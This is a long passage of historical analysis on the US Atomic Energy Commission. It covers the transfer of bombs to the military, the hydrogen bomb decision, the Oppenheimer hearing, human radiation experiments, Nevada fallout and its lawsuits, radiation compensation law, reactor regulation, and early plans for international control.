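In April 1951, without consulting the AEC, Truman ordered part of the war reserve of atomic weapons transferred to the military. According to the Department of Energy, he called the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, to his office on April 6 to explain. Dean regarded the order as ending the commission's civilian responsibility for those weapons. A 1956 agreement let the AEC appoint military officers as its "custodians," so a bomb could officially remain in civilian custody while soldiers guarded it. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the AEC held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. By the time he left in 1961, the military held 90 percent of about 18,000.

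Wellerstein gives several reasons for the change. The Soviet bomb and the war in Korea made speed seem more important, and the commissioners who followed Lilienthal cared less about custody or trusted the military more. Early bombs had removable cores that the AEC could store separately, but designers later sealed the cores inside the weapons. Wellerstein does not treat the sealed cores as a purely technical cause, because a government determined to keep civilian custody could have asked for different designs.

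From 1957, Eisenhower also weakened the president's sole authority by issuing directives that let commanders use nuclear weapons in certain situations without asking him. Most of the weapons were by then in military hands, so those commanders would not need the AEC to give them the bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb

The commission and the Defense Department usually decided together whether to develop a new type of bomb. The decision on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super," went to the president because its expected yield was 100 to 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In a Super, an ordinary fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. A fission bomb's yield is limited, but engineers could make a Super more powerful by adding deuterium, which was cheap.

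The campaign to build the hydrogen bomb began within two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test. On October 5, 1949, Commissioner Lewis Strauss proposed to his colleagues an effort as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez joined the campaign, as did Senator Brien McMahon, and by the middle of the month they were lobbying the Pentagon. Strauss had also raised the matter with Truman's national security aide, Sidney Souers, who relayed the president's encouragement.

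At Strauss's request, the question went to the General Advisory Committee, the AEC's panel of scientific advisers. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, with Oppenheimer in the chair and Glenn Seaborg away in Europe. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years but unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they urged the commission to study new plants for fissile material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

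Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, and they hoped American restraint would set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light," but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge might work without inspectors because a country would have to test the bomb and others could probably detect the test. All eight advisers wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

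The commissioners voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time, and Lilienthal sent Truman their joint memorandum in November 1949 (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry DeWolf Smyth formed the majority. Lilienthal thought Americans already relied too heavily on atomic weapons for their security. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and, if that failed, to develop the bomb if the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that renouncing it might give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

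All five agreed that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable. They told Truman that a general discussion would reveal no secrets, because the principles were already well known. They also warned him that the Joint Committee was about to act. Some of its members had just returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic for an immediate program, and McMahon planned to convene the full committee within weeks.

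Truman referred the question to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, writes in The New York Review of Books that the committee mattered little. It met only twice, and the first meeting was so stormy that Acheson afterward dealt with the other two men separately. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word argument for the bomb, written with his aide William Borden. Johnson gave a paper by the Joint Chiefs directly to the president. By January 19 Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position made sense and that he wanted a report soon, because newspapers were starting to discuss the subject.

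The committee of three brought Truman its recommendation on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and when everyone nodded he replied, "we have no choice." He cut Lilienthal's objections short and did not read the supporting analysis.

### Who took part and what the public knew

Fifteen people, none of them elected officials, formally advised Truman through the AEC or his special committee: the eight scientists, the five commissioners, and the secretaries of state and defense. Others involved included the Joint Chiefs, a few scientists and staff, and members of the Joint Committee. *Super Bomb*, by Young and Schilling, draws on interviews with more than sixty people who had some part in the decision.

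The public learned by accident that the government was considering a hydrogen bomb, when a senator mentioned it on television on November 1. No newspaper story followed for nearly three weeks, and substantial articles appeared only in mid-January. Truman announced his decision that month in a low-key statement that the AEC would continue its work on all kinds of atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb." In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb* (1950) reported that later in March the commission told everyone in its program to stop discussing the technical side of the subject, even information that was already public.

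Bundy's article defends Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, given the options his advisers presented. Bundy reasons that Soviet scientists already knew the weapon might be possible, and nothing suggests that Stalin hesitated. But he objects that nobody offered Truman a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which the United States could have monitored from outside Soviet territory with the methods that had just detected the first Soviet atomic test. He considers such a ban close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

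The commissioners' memorandum contained the elements of that idea. The commissioners mentioned in one place that two advisers favored a pledge conditional on a Soviet one, and in another that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test, but they did not connect the two points. The scientists had agreed to keep their advice secret, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain theirs. Wider discussion would have given somebody a chance to develop the proposal. Stalin might still have refused it, and Bundy has no evidence that Stalin would have accepted.

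The need for speed was a weak reason for limiting the discussion. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the American and Soviet tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen explosion and still caught up in time. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

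Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the AEC, and he needed a security clearance to see Restricted Data. In November 1953 Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to keep Oppenheimer away from secret information while they investigated. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December. In *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, McMillan (2018) begins the story with the secret debate of 1949, in which Oppenheimer opposed both Strauss and Borden.

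Kenneth Nichols, once Groves's deputy and now the commission's general manager, signed the charges. Most concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, many of whom the army had known about when Groves cleared him in 1943. But Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb both before and after Truman's decision.

A three-member board chosen by the commission heard the case in closed session in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secret matters. The board's lawyer could use government files that they had not seen. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and sending Strauss reports on his discussions with his lawyers. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance.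 On June 29, the day before his contract was due to expire, the commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one, with Smyth dissenting.

The commissioners had some grounds for concern. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to army security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. The majority said it based its ruling on his character and associations, not his advice on the hydrogen bomb, but the board had called his conduct on that subject disturbing.

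The commissioners could have stopped taking Oppenheimer's advice by letting his contract lapse. Instead, they revoked his clearance, which also prevented other parts of the government from consulting him on atomic weapons. He could still speak in public, but he could no longer see the facts behind current policy or answer officials who claimed to know better. Other scientists with clearances had reason to conclude that unwelcome advice could later count against them.

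In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 ruling that had revoked his clearance. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites a "flawed process" that broke the AEC's own regulations, as well as later evidence of bias.

### The Joint Committee as overseer

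Few congressional committees have had as much legal power over an agency as the Joint Committee had over the AEC. The AEC had to keep the committee fully and currently informed, and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department. From 1958 the president had to send the committee most military agreements for sharing atomic weapons information with allies, and Congress had sixty days to block them.

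James Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, written in about 1960, describes how officials got around these powers. Ramey worked for the committee, so he had an interest in presenting it as a frustrated watchdog, but his complaints are specific. The Defense Department reported only matters it considered significant, and only after it had decided them, although the committee understood the law to cover pending decisions too. American hydrogen warheads were to go on missiles owned by Britain and other allies, under a "two-key" system that required both the United States and the ally to take part in a launch. The committee received no official account of this system until it asked for one.

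Committee members who learned a secret usually could not use it in public debate. Ramey writes that they tried to obey the security rules, and that this sometimes prevented "full and free discussion of policy issues." Executive officials were less careful. Newspapers printed leaked accounts of the two-key system, and even photographs of it, while the Defense Department still classified the information as secret. An official could start a public debate with a leak while committee members had to keep quiet about the rest of the facts.

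The committee also favored expanding the weapons program. McMahon wanted the hydrogen bomb before most of Truman's scientific advisers had given their views, and Hewlett and Duncan describe a "military-Congressional alliance" behind it. In 1951 members of Congress joined the armed forces in demanding more production. Ramey's notes refer to the committee's long-standing interest in more plutonium, and in 1958 Congress authorized $145 million for a new production reactor at Hanford. The committee questioned the executive closely, especially over who held the weapons. But the commissioners who wanted to limit the weapons program could expect little help from it, and in 1949 its pressure was one reason they asked Truman for an early decision.

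### The case for a small group

The best evidence for leaving these decisions to so few people is Truman's refusal in July 1948 to transfer the bombs from civilian to military hands. He heard both sides in one meeting and decided in two days, during a crisis in which he feared war. The armed services were united against the AEC, and a larger body might have found it harder to refuse them. Lilienthal could take the commission's case directly to Truman, who did not need anyone's consent to refuse. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude toward atomic attacks in those years could have been disastrous, particularly in Europe and China. He also notes that civilian control did not keep the stockpile small.

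Much of this protection depended on Truman personally. His commissioners had the expertise to resist the military but could not overrule a president who agreed with it. Eisenhower used the same clause to give the military most of the stockpile, and allowed commanders to use some of it without asking him first.

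## The Atomic Energy Commission as judge of its own safety

By 1961 the AEC had handed most of its bombs to the military, but it kept nearly all of its other work. It designed and tested weapons, promoted civilian atomic power, set limits on the radiation that workers and the public could receive, and decided which facts about radiation people could read. The 1946 Act required the commission to protect health and let it choose how. Officials who suspected that a test or experiment had hurt someone worked for the organization that would have to admit the harm.

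### The plutonium injections

Between April 1945 and July 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum, doctors injected eighteen people with plutonium at hospitals in Rochester, Oak Ridge, Chicago and San Francisco. The Manhattan Project wanted a way to estimate, from a worker's urine and feces, how much plutonium remained in the body. The patients had no prospect of benefiting. At Chicago the doctors chose people who were dying, so that the plutonium would not have time to cause cancer. Doctors elsewhere chose less carefully or misdiagnosed some patients, and a few were still alive more than twenty years later.

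The AEC learned of the injections when it took over from the army. In February 1947 one of its declassification officers blocked the release of a report on two of the patients, warning that it exposed the government to "a devastating lawsuit." On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote a memorandum setting the general rule that documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" were to be secret. Deseret News' *fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted the rule when the memorandum became public.

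That same month the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions to protect patients in future research. An experiment had to offer some chance of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. The *ACHRE Report*, by the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, later found that officials also used these conditions to decide which earlier experiments they could declassify. Experiments that had violated the conditions stayed secret.

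The last plutonium injection took place in July 1947, under the AEC and after Wilson's letter. Two doctors attested that the patient, Elmer Allen, had agreed to an experimental procedure. The committee thought it unlikely that anyone had told him the procedure could not help him.

Fear of claims also affected ordinary medical papers. Until at least April 1949, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff reviewed research reports before release. In a 1948 review found by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the Insurance Branch said a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though it had no firm objection to publishing it. The main report on the plutonium patients, finished in 1950, became the basis for safety procedures throughout the industry, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. When the AEC followed up the surviving patients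 in 1973, its officials falsely told Allen's doctor and the families of dead patients that the study concerned past medical treatment.

### What the 1995 committee found

President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, after newspaper reports on the plutonium injections, and gave its fourteen members access to secret files. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Several agencies paid for the experiments, and only fragments of the records survive for most of them.

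Most of the experiments used radioactive tracers, small doses that let doctors follow a substance through the body, and probably did no physical harm. But some tracer studies raised children's lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by amounts that would be unacceptable today, and in several other studies patients died soon after receiving large doses. Researchers generally tried to keep risks low but paid much less attention to consent. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly experimented on patients without telling them. The committee still blamed officials and researchers for having no protections in place when the research could not help the patient.

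The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any of the eighteen patients. It did conclude that the injections were unethical, and it rejected national security as an excuse. The committee reasoned that secrecy might have required hiding the name of the metal, but it did not require deceiving patients, and some people had written to the AEC to volunteer. Clinton apologized on the government's behalf. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust* reports that by the end of 1996 the government had settled with the sixteen families of plutonium patients that had come forward.

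In the deadliest case the committee studied, at least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer after breathing radon, a radioactive gas, in poorly ventilated mines that supplied the weapons program. Government researchers observed the men as they worked, rather than experimenting on them, but did not adequately warn them that their exposures were well above levels known to be dangerous. The AEC bought the ore but maintained that its authority began only when the ore left the ground. In 1967, the Secretary of Labor set the first federal limit on radon in the mines.

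### Fallout in Nevada and Utah

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded more than a hundred bombs in the open air in Nevada. The president approved each series. The AEC wrote the plans for measuring fallout and informing residents, and its own test staff carried them out.

An internal committee that reviewed the test site in the spring of 1953 conceded that "good fortune" had helped to keep fallout in nearby towns within the permitted limits. But at five in the morning on May 19, the AEC fired a 32-kiloton bomb called Harry, and a slight change of wind carried the fallout over St. George, Utah. The Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War* reports that shortly after nine, a monitor who had a reading of 0.3 roentgen per hour (the roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure) warned local officials that people should take cover, and that residents were back on the streets by noon. AEC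 officials put the potential lifetime dose in the town at up to 6 roentgens. The AEC's limit for workers at the test site was 3.9 roentgens in thirteen weeks.

Children faced a further danger from milk. Fallout contains iodine-131, which cows take in with grass and pass into their milk. It then collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk. The monitor in St. George considered taking samples from local dairies but bought a few from stores instead, to avoid causing alarm. Scientists later estimated that the children's thyroid doses ranged from trivial to possibly high enough to cause abnormalities. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so parents who knew about it could have avoided most of the dose by using powdered milk for a few weeks.

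In Washington, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert told his colleagues that they had a "serious psychological problem" and should consider testing outside the country. The commissioners had just agreed to add a larger test, Climax, expected to yield 70 kilotons. Zuckert pointed out that they were asking President Eisenhower to approve it without telling him its size or possible dangers. Lewis Strauss, then Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy, first recommended refusing, then changed his mind because canceling might delay hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. Eisenhower complained that officials should have raised the matter three months earlier, but he approved it. Climax produced much less off-site fallout than Harry.

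Outside criticism did not last long. Representative Douglas Stringfellow of Utah complained publicly that his constituents were alarmed. AEC staff visited his office and took him to watch a test. Two weeks later he reported that he had made speeches and radio broadcasts assuring Utah that the fallout was too weak to harm anyone. He had no independent measurements to check the AEC's claims against.

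The hydrogen bomb test Bravo, in March 1954, exposed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to heavy fallout and made fallout an international issue. That May, an AEC official laid Bravo's fallout pattern over a map of the eastern United States, as if the bomb had exploded at Washington. Half of New York City's population would have received a fatal dose if fully exposed. The AEC classified the map as secret. By the autumn Strauss, now chairman, wanted to publish an account of fallout, but the State and Defense Departments objected, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought too much had already been said. The report came out in February 1955.

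In a statement issued with it, Strauss said that the hazard from the Nevada tests "has been successfully confined to the controlled area of the Test Site." He put the highest actual dose in any nearby community at less than a third of what the AEC allowed its workers in a year. Workers were allowed 3.9 roentgens per thirteen weeks, so a third of the yearly limit was about 5 roentgens. His figure may be defensible, because people in St. George spent much of their time indoors and would have received less than the potential 6 roentgens. But a limit for adults who had chosen the work, and whose exposure the AEC measured individually, was a poor test of safety for children drinking local milk.

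### The sheep

About 11,700 sheep were grazing north and east of the test site in the spring of 1953. About 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer, according to figures from Harold Knapp, a former AEC official, in the Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*. The AEC had already paid ranchers for twenty horses with radiation burns on their backs, but it announced that radioactivity from the tests was evidently "not responsible for deaths and illness among sheep," according to Three Mile Island Alert (2024), an advocacy group. The AEC blamed poor forage and bad weather.

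Utah ranchers sued and lost in 1956. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*, citing a report in Science, says they lost largely because the AEC had classified the relevant information. Knapp later reconstructed the exposures in his spare time and concluded that the ewes had eaten radioactive grass and that radioactive iodine had reached the lambs before birth. In August 1980 a House subcommittee found that fallout was more likely than not the cause, and that the AEC had knowingly disregarded the evidence.

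The ranchers went back to court, and in 1982 Sherman Christensen, the judge who had ruled against them in 1956, found that government officials had deceived him, and he ordered a new trial. An appeals court reversed him the next year because it did not think the evidence proved fraud, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Congress and Christensen had both concluded that the AEC misled people about the sheep, but the ranchers never won damages.

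### Allen v. United States

Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over some 500 deaths and injuries that they attributed to fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as a sample in a thirteen-week trial. In 1984 he ruled against the government on nine and left one open. He ruled for the government on the other fourteen, mostly because the link between fallout and the illness was too weak. Monson (1985), in *Allen v. United States*, calls the decision a landmark because it held the government liable for injuries from low-level radiation.

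Jenkins based liability on the AEC's failure to adequately measure people's exposure and its failure to adequately warn them. Its staff had monitored places but not individuals, had not tested milk properly "in order to avoid arousing public concern," and had given film badges, which record radiation, to only some residents.

In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards without deciding whether the AEC had been negligent or whether fallout had caused the cancers. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, called "discretionary functions," even if officials abuse their discretion. Jenkins had applied the exemption to senior officials who planned the tests but not to the staff who ran them. A month after his ruling, the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about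 aircraft inspections. The appeals court therefore asked only whether anyone had broken a specific, binding instruction, and found no example. It said the plaintiffs were essentially arguing that the government could have made better plans, which was "probably correct" but "insufficient" for liability.

The AEC's combination of roles was decisive here. Congress had ordered it only in general terms to protect health, and the AEC then wrote the detailed safety plans for its own tests, so staff who followed a weak plan broke no rule. If an outside body had set binding requirements for testing milk or warning towns, a breach could have supported a claim. Judge Monroe McKay, who agreed with the result reluctantly, wrote that the old principle that "the king can do no wrong" still applied, and that only Congress could help the victims. Another appeals court had used the same exemption in 1985 to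 dismiss a suit by uranium miners (*Begay v. United States*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1985). But the exemption had limits, and in a later case Judge Norris and his colleagues refused to dismiss claims by 220 people who had worked at the test site.

### Compensation

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. Claimants must show that they lived or worked in a listed area for long enough and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused it. Many of the people who lost at the Allen trial could not have proved this, since a cancer caused by fallout looks the same as any other. The drawback is that the program pays some people whose cancers had other causes and refuses others who lived just outside the listed areas.

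The law expired in June 2024, and new claimants could get no compensation for a year (Stone, 2025). Congress revived and expanded it on July 4, 2025, as part of a large budget act. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* gives the current terms.

| Claimants | Main condition, besides a listed disease | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Usually one year in Utah, Idaho, New Mexico or listed counties of Arizona and Nevada during the testing period | $100,000 |
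| Test participants | Presence at an American atmospheric test before 1963 | $100,000, less any veterans' payment for the same illness |
| Uranium workers | Usually one year of mining, milling, ore transport or similar work in one of eleven states, 1942–1990 | $100,000 |
| People exposed to Manhattan Project waste | Two years in listed areas of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky or Alaska after January 1, 1949 | $50,000 or documented medical costs, whichever is greater; $25,000 to survivors |

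Downwinders had previously received $50,000. The Arms Control Association's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* reports an official estimate that the program could cost $7.7 billion in total. New Mexico residents, who lived nearest to the first atomic test in 1945, became eligible only with the renewal. Claims must arrive by December 31, 2027. A bill published by Rep. Moylan's office (2026) would cover more places and raise the downwinders' payment to $150,000.

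### Harms of secrecy and harms of the bomb

Any country that built atomic weapons in the 1940s and 1950s would probably have injured some of its own people. The Soviet Union and Britain also tested bombs in the open air. The plutonium injections began under the army, and American doctors of the time used patients in much the same way in research unrelated to weapons. A more open AEC would still have exploded bombs in Nevada if Congress and the president had wanted the tests.

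Secrecy added three kinds of harm. It prevented people from protecting themselves, as with the milk in St. George. It also kept victims from seeking redress while witnesses and records survived, and it destroyed trust. The families of the plutonium patients learned the facts decades late, and the ranchers went to trial without the AEC's evidence. The American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the presidential committee's judgment that the radiation probably did less damage than the initial secrecy and the later failures of honesty. That is plausible for the tracer studies and the plutonium injections, but not for the uranium miners, hundreds of whom died.

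The miners' deaths also show a problem besides secrecy. The government needed ore, and no agency with the power to stop the mining had safety as its main job. The danger of radon was already known, and the committee thought that ventilating the mines and warning the men would probably not have threatened national security.

Much of the AEC's secrecy did not protect military information. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that AEC officials privately cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for secrecy, while telling the public that only national security justified it. In the early 1950s, for instance, the AEC used a cover story about natural radium while collecting human bones, including those of stillborn infants, to measure strontium-90, a fallout product that lodges in bone. When the committee asked surviving participants in 1995 for the security reason,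 they had trouble reconstructing one.

The AEC had a serious defense of its record. Its reactors produced radioactive isotopes that changed medicine. In an early report to Congress, it counted more than 1,800 isotope shipments in one year to nearly 300 institutions, which had to publish their results. By 1955, less than 5 percent of its medical research program was classified. The data from the plutonium patients still help to protect nuclear workers. Acute radiation killed very few AEC employees, and the agency regularly reported fewer disabling injuries per hour worked than American industry as a whole. That comparison was fair for falls and burns, but it left out cancers that appeared decades later and the miners, who worked for private companies.

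The AEC was also more cautious than the armed forces. In 1953 the Defense Department wanted troops closer to the explosions than the AEC's exposure limits allowed. The AEC warned that exceeding the limits could be hazardous, then let the military take responsibility. Volunteer officers at one test received up to 16.3 roentgens. In 1954 the AEC refused to let the military explode a bomb of more than ten kilotons at ground level in Nevada, because of the fallout. AEC officials believed that the country might soon have to fight the Soviet Union and that public fear could close the test site. The Cold War explains why they took risks with fallout, but not why they told residents that there was no risk.

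### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactors to licensed private owners, though the government owned the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The Act required the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. These duties conflicted whenever a safety requirement might make a reactor too expensive to build.

Companies hesitated at first, so the AEC offered them free research and waived charges for fuel. The companies also worried about accidents. In March 1957 the AEC published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor near a city, though extremely unlikely, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress responded that September with the Price–Anderson Act, which limited the total liability for one accident to $560 million, with the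 government paying most of it. When Brookhaven's scientists revised the study in the mid-1960s, they found that the larger reactors then on order could do much more damage. The AEC did not publish the revision, and the working papers came out only in 1973.

The first open fight over a license concerned the Fermi reactor, which a group of companies led by Detroit Edison planned to build on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the AEC's own committee of reactor safety experts advised that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. The AEC issued a construction permit two months later and tried to keep the advice confidential, even from the Joint Committee. Congress responded by making the safety committee permanent by law and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold public hearings.

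Labor unions sued to stop the reactor. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the AEC, holding that it could permit construction first and decide on safety later, before the reactor ran. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that by then the companies would have spent so much that the AEC would find it hard to refuse permission to operate. The AEC let the reactor operate, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. Both sides could claim support from the accident, since the experts' doubts had been reasonable and the reactor's safety systems had worked.

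The AEC separated its regulatory staff from its general manager in 1961, but both still reported to the same five commissioners. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, argued that the permitted dose to the public could cause thousands of cancers a year if everyone received it, and they called for a limit one-tenth as high. The AEC disputed their calculations because no reactor exposed the whole population to the limit. In 1971 it proposed design standards that would cut the dose at a reactor's boundary to about one percent of the old limit.

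A dispute over emergency cooling did the AEC more damage. A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks, pumps must quickly flood the core with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water did not reach the model core the way computer programs had predicted it would. The AEC issued interim rules and expected a short hearing on them. The hearing began in January 1972 and took up more than a hundred days, partly because the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics from Cambridge, Massachusetts, was able to question the AEC's experts. Several researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate, which outsiders had not known before the hearing. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973.

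### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the commission

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC applied it narrowly. Its licensing boards considered environmental effects only if someone raised them at the hearing, and they accepted other agencies' certificates on matters such as the warm water that reactors discharge. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules.

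In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the AEC's reading "makes a mockery of the Act." It ordered the AEC to weigh for itself the environmental harm from each plant, including plants already under construction. The judges could decide this without secret information or technical judgment about reactors, but they needed a law that told the AEC specifically what to do. The plaintiffs in the Allen case would lack such a law. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, and licensing nearly stopped while his staff rewrote the rules. That October he told an industry audience that the AEC's job was to serve the public interest, not to solve the industry's problems.

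The conflict between promotion and regulation was only one reason for breaking up the AEC. President Nixon also wanted a single agency for research on all kinds of energy, which became urgent after the 1973 oil embargo, and putting reactor licensing inside that agency made little sense. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the AEC closed in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, reactor research and weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. After the split, the weapons plants were still under an agency that both ran them and judged most of their safety.

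The Joint Committee had helped write the laws that promoted nuclear power, and by the 1970s critics in Congress regarded it as the industry's ally. In January 1977 the House divided the committee's authority over legislation among several other committees, and Congress abolished it later that year.

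## The Acheson–Lilienthal report

While Congress was deciding who should own atomic energy in the United States, five consultants to the State Department worked out how one body might own the dangerous parts of it worldwide. They drew on proposals that a few scientists and officials had been making since 1944, mostly in secret.

### Early proposals, 1944–1945

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Manhattan Project on reaching England. He wanted the American and British governments to discuss control of the bomb with their wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, before they finished building it. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) contains parts of the memorandum he gave Roosevelt in the summer of 1944. In it he argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security."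 He thought that preventing a secret arms race would require great openness about industry and military preparations, which no government would accept without a guarantee of its own safety. But the allies could learn how sincere the others were by asking what each government would concede. In March 1945 he added that if they waited until rivals were well advanced, an offer to discuss control would look like coercion.

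In their Hyde Park note of September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill refused to tell the world about the bomb as a step towards international control. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. They also ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant reached a view close to Bohr's the same month. According to the Department of Energy, Bush suspected that Roosevelt wanted the United States and Britain to keep the bomb to themselves and control the peace, and he feared that this would drive the Soviet Union into an all-out bomb program. He and Conant proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organization, with access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt. The Nuclear Secrecy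 Blog's *Biological Warfare* (2012) recounts that Bush and Conant then worked openly on international rules for biological warfare, secretly hoping to test the kind of rules they would recommend for the bomb.

After Hiroshima the subject was public, but sharing atomic secrets was unpopular. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* cites polls from September 1945 in which about 70 percent of the public and more than 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing them. On November 3, a week before Truman was to meet the British and Canadian prime ministers, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed three stages. Nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange information on industrial uses, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. An inspection system would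 start during the second stage.

Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the country keep making fissile material but store it as metal bars and eventually invite inspectors to look at them. The United States could still turn the bars into bombs, but this would take time, so other countries would no longer have to fear a sudden attack.

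Truman and the two prime ministers adopted the substance of Bush's plan in their declaration of November 15, and the Soviet government joined the effort at a meeting in Moscow in December. By January 1946 the United Nations had a commission on atomic control, but the United States still had no detailed plan to put before it.

### The consultants

Byrnes gave the job of preparing one to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. On January 23 they appointed a Board of Consultants to do most of the work. David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board. Its other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer; Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a chemist and vice president of Monsanto; and Harry Winne, who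 directed engineering policy at General Electric.

The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked almost full time for seven weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recalled that they had expected only to list alternatives but unanimously recommended one. The Department of Energy credits Oppenheimer with leading them to the report's main idea, the Atomic Development Authority. Four of the five came from large business or public enterprises, which may help explain why they proposed something like a corporation to solve a policing problem.

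Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with Lilienthal's board of consultants and sent the final version to Byrnes on March 17. The State Department published it on March 28 as a basis for public discussion, without adopting it as policy.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The obvious plan in 1946 was to ban atomic weapons by treaty, let each country run its own reactors and mines, and send inspectors to check compliance. The consultants began by asking what those inspectors would have to do.

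Peaceful and military programs used much the same materials and plants, and no single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward. One gaseous diffusion plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors to check individual people as well as meters and accounts. Other inspectors would have to track where scientists worked, and probably track students too.

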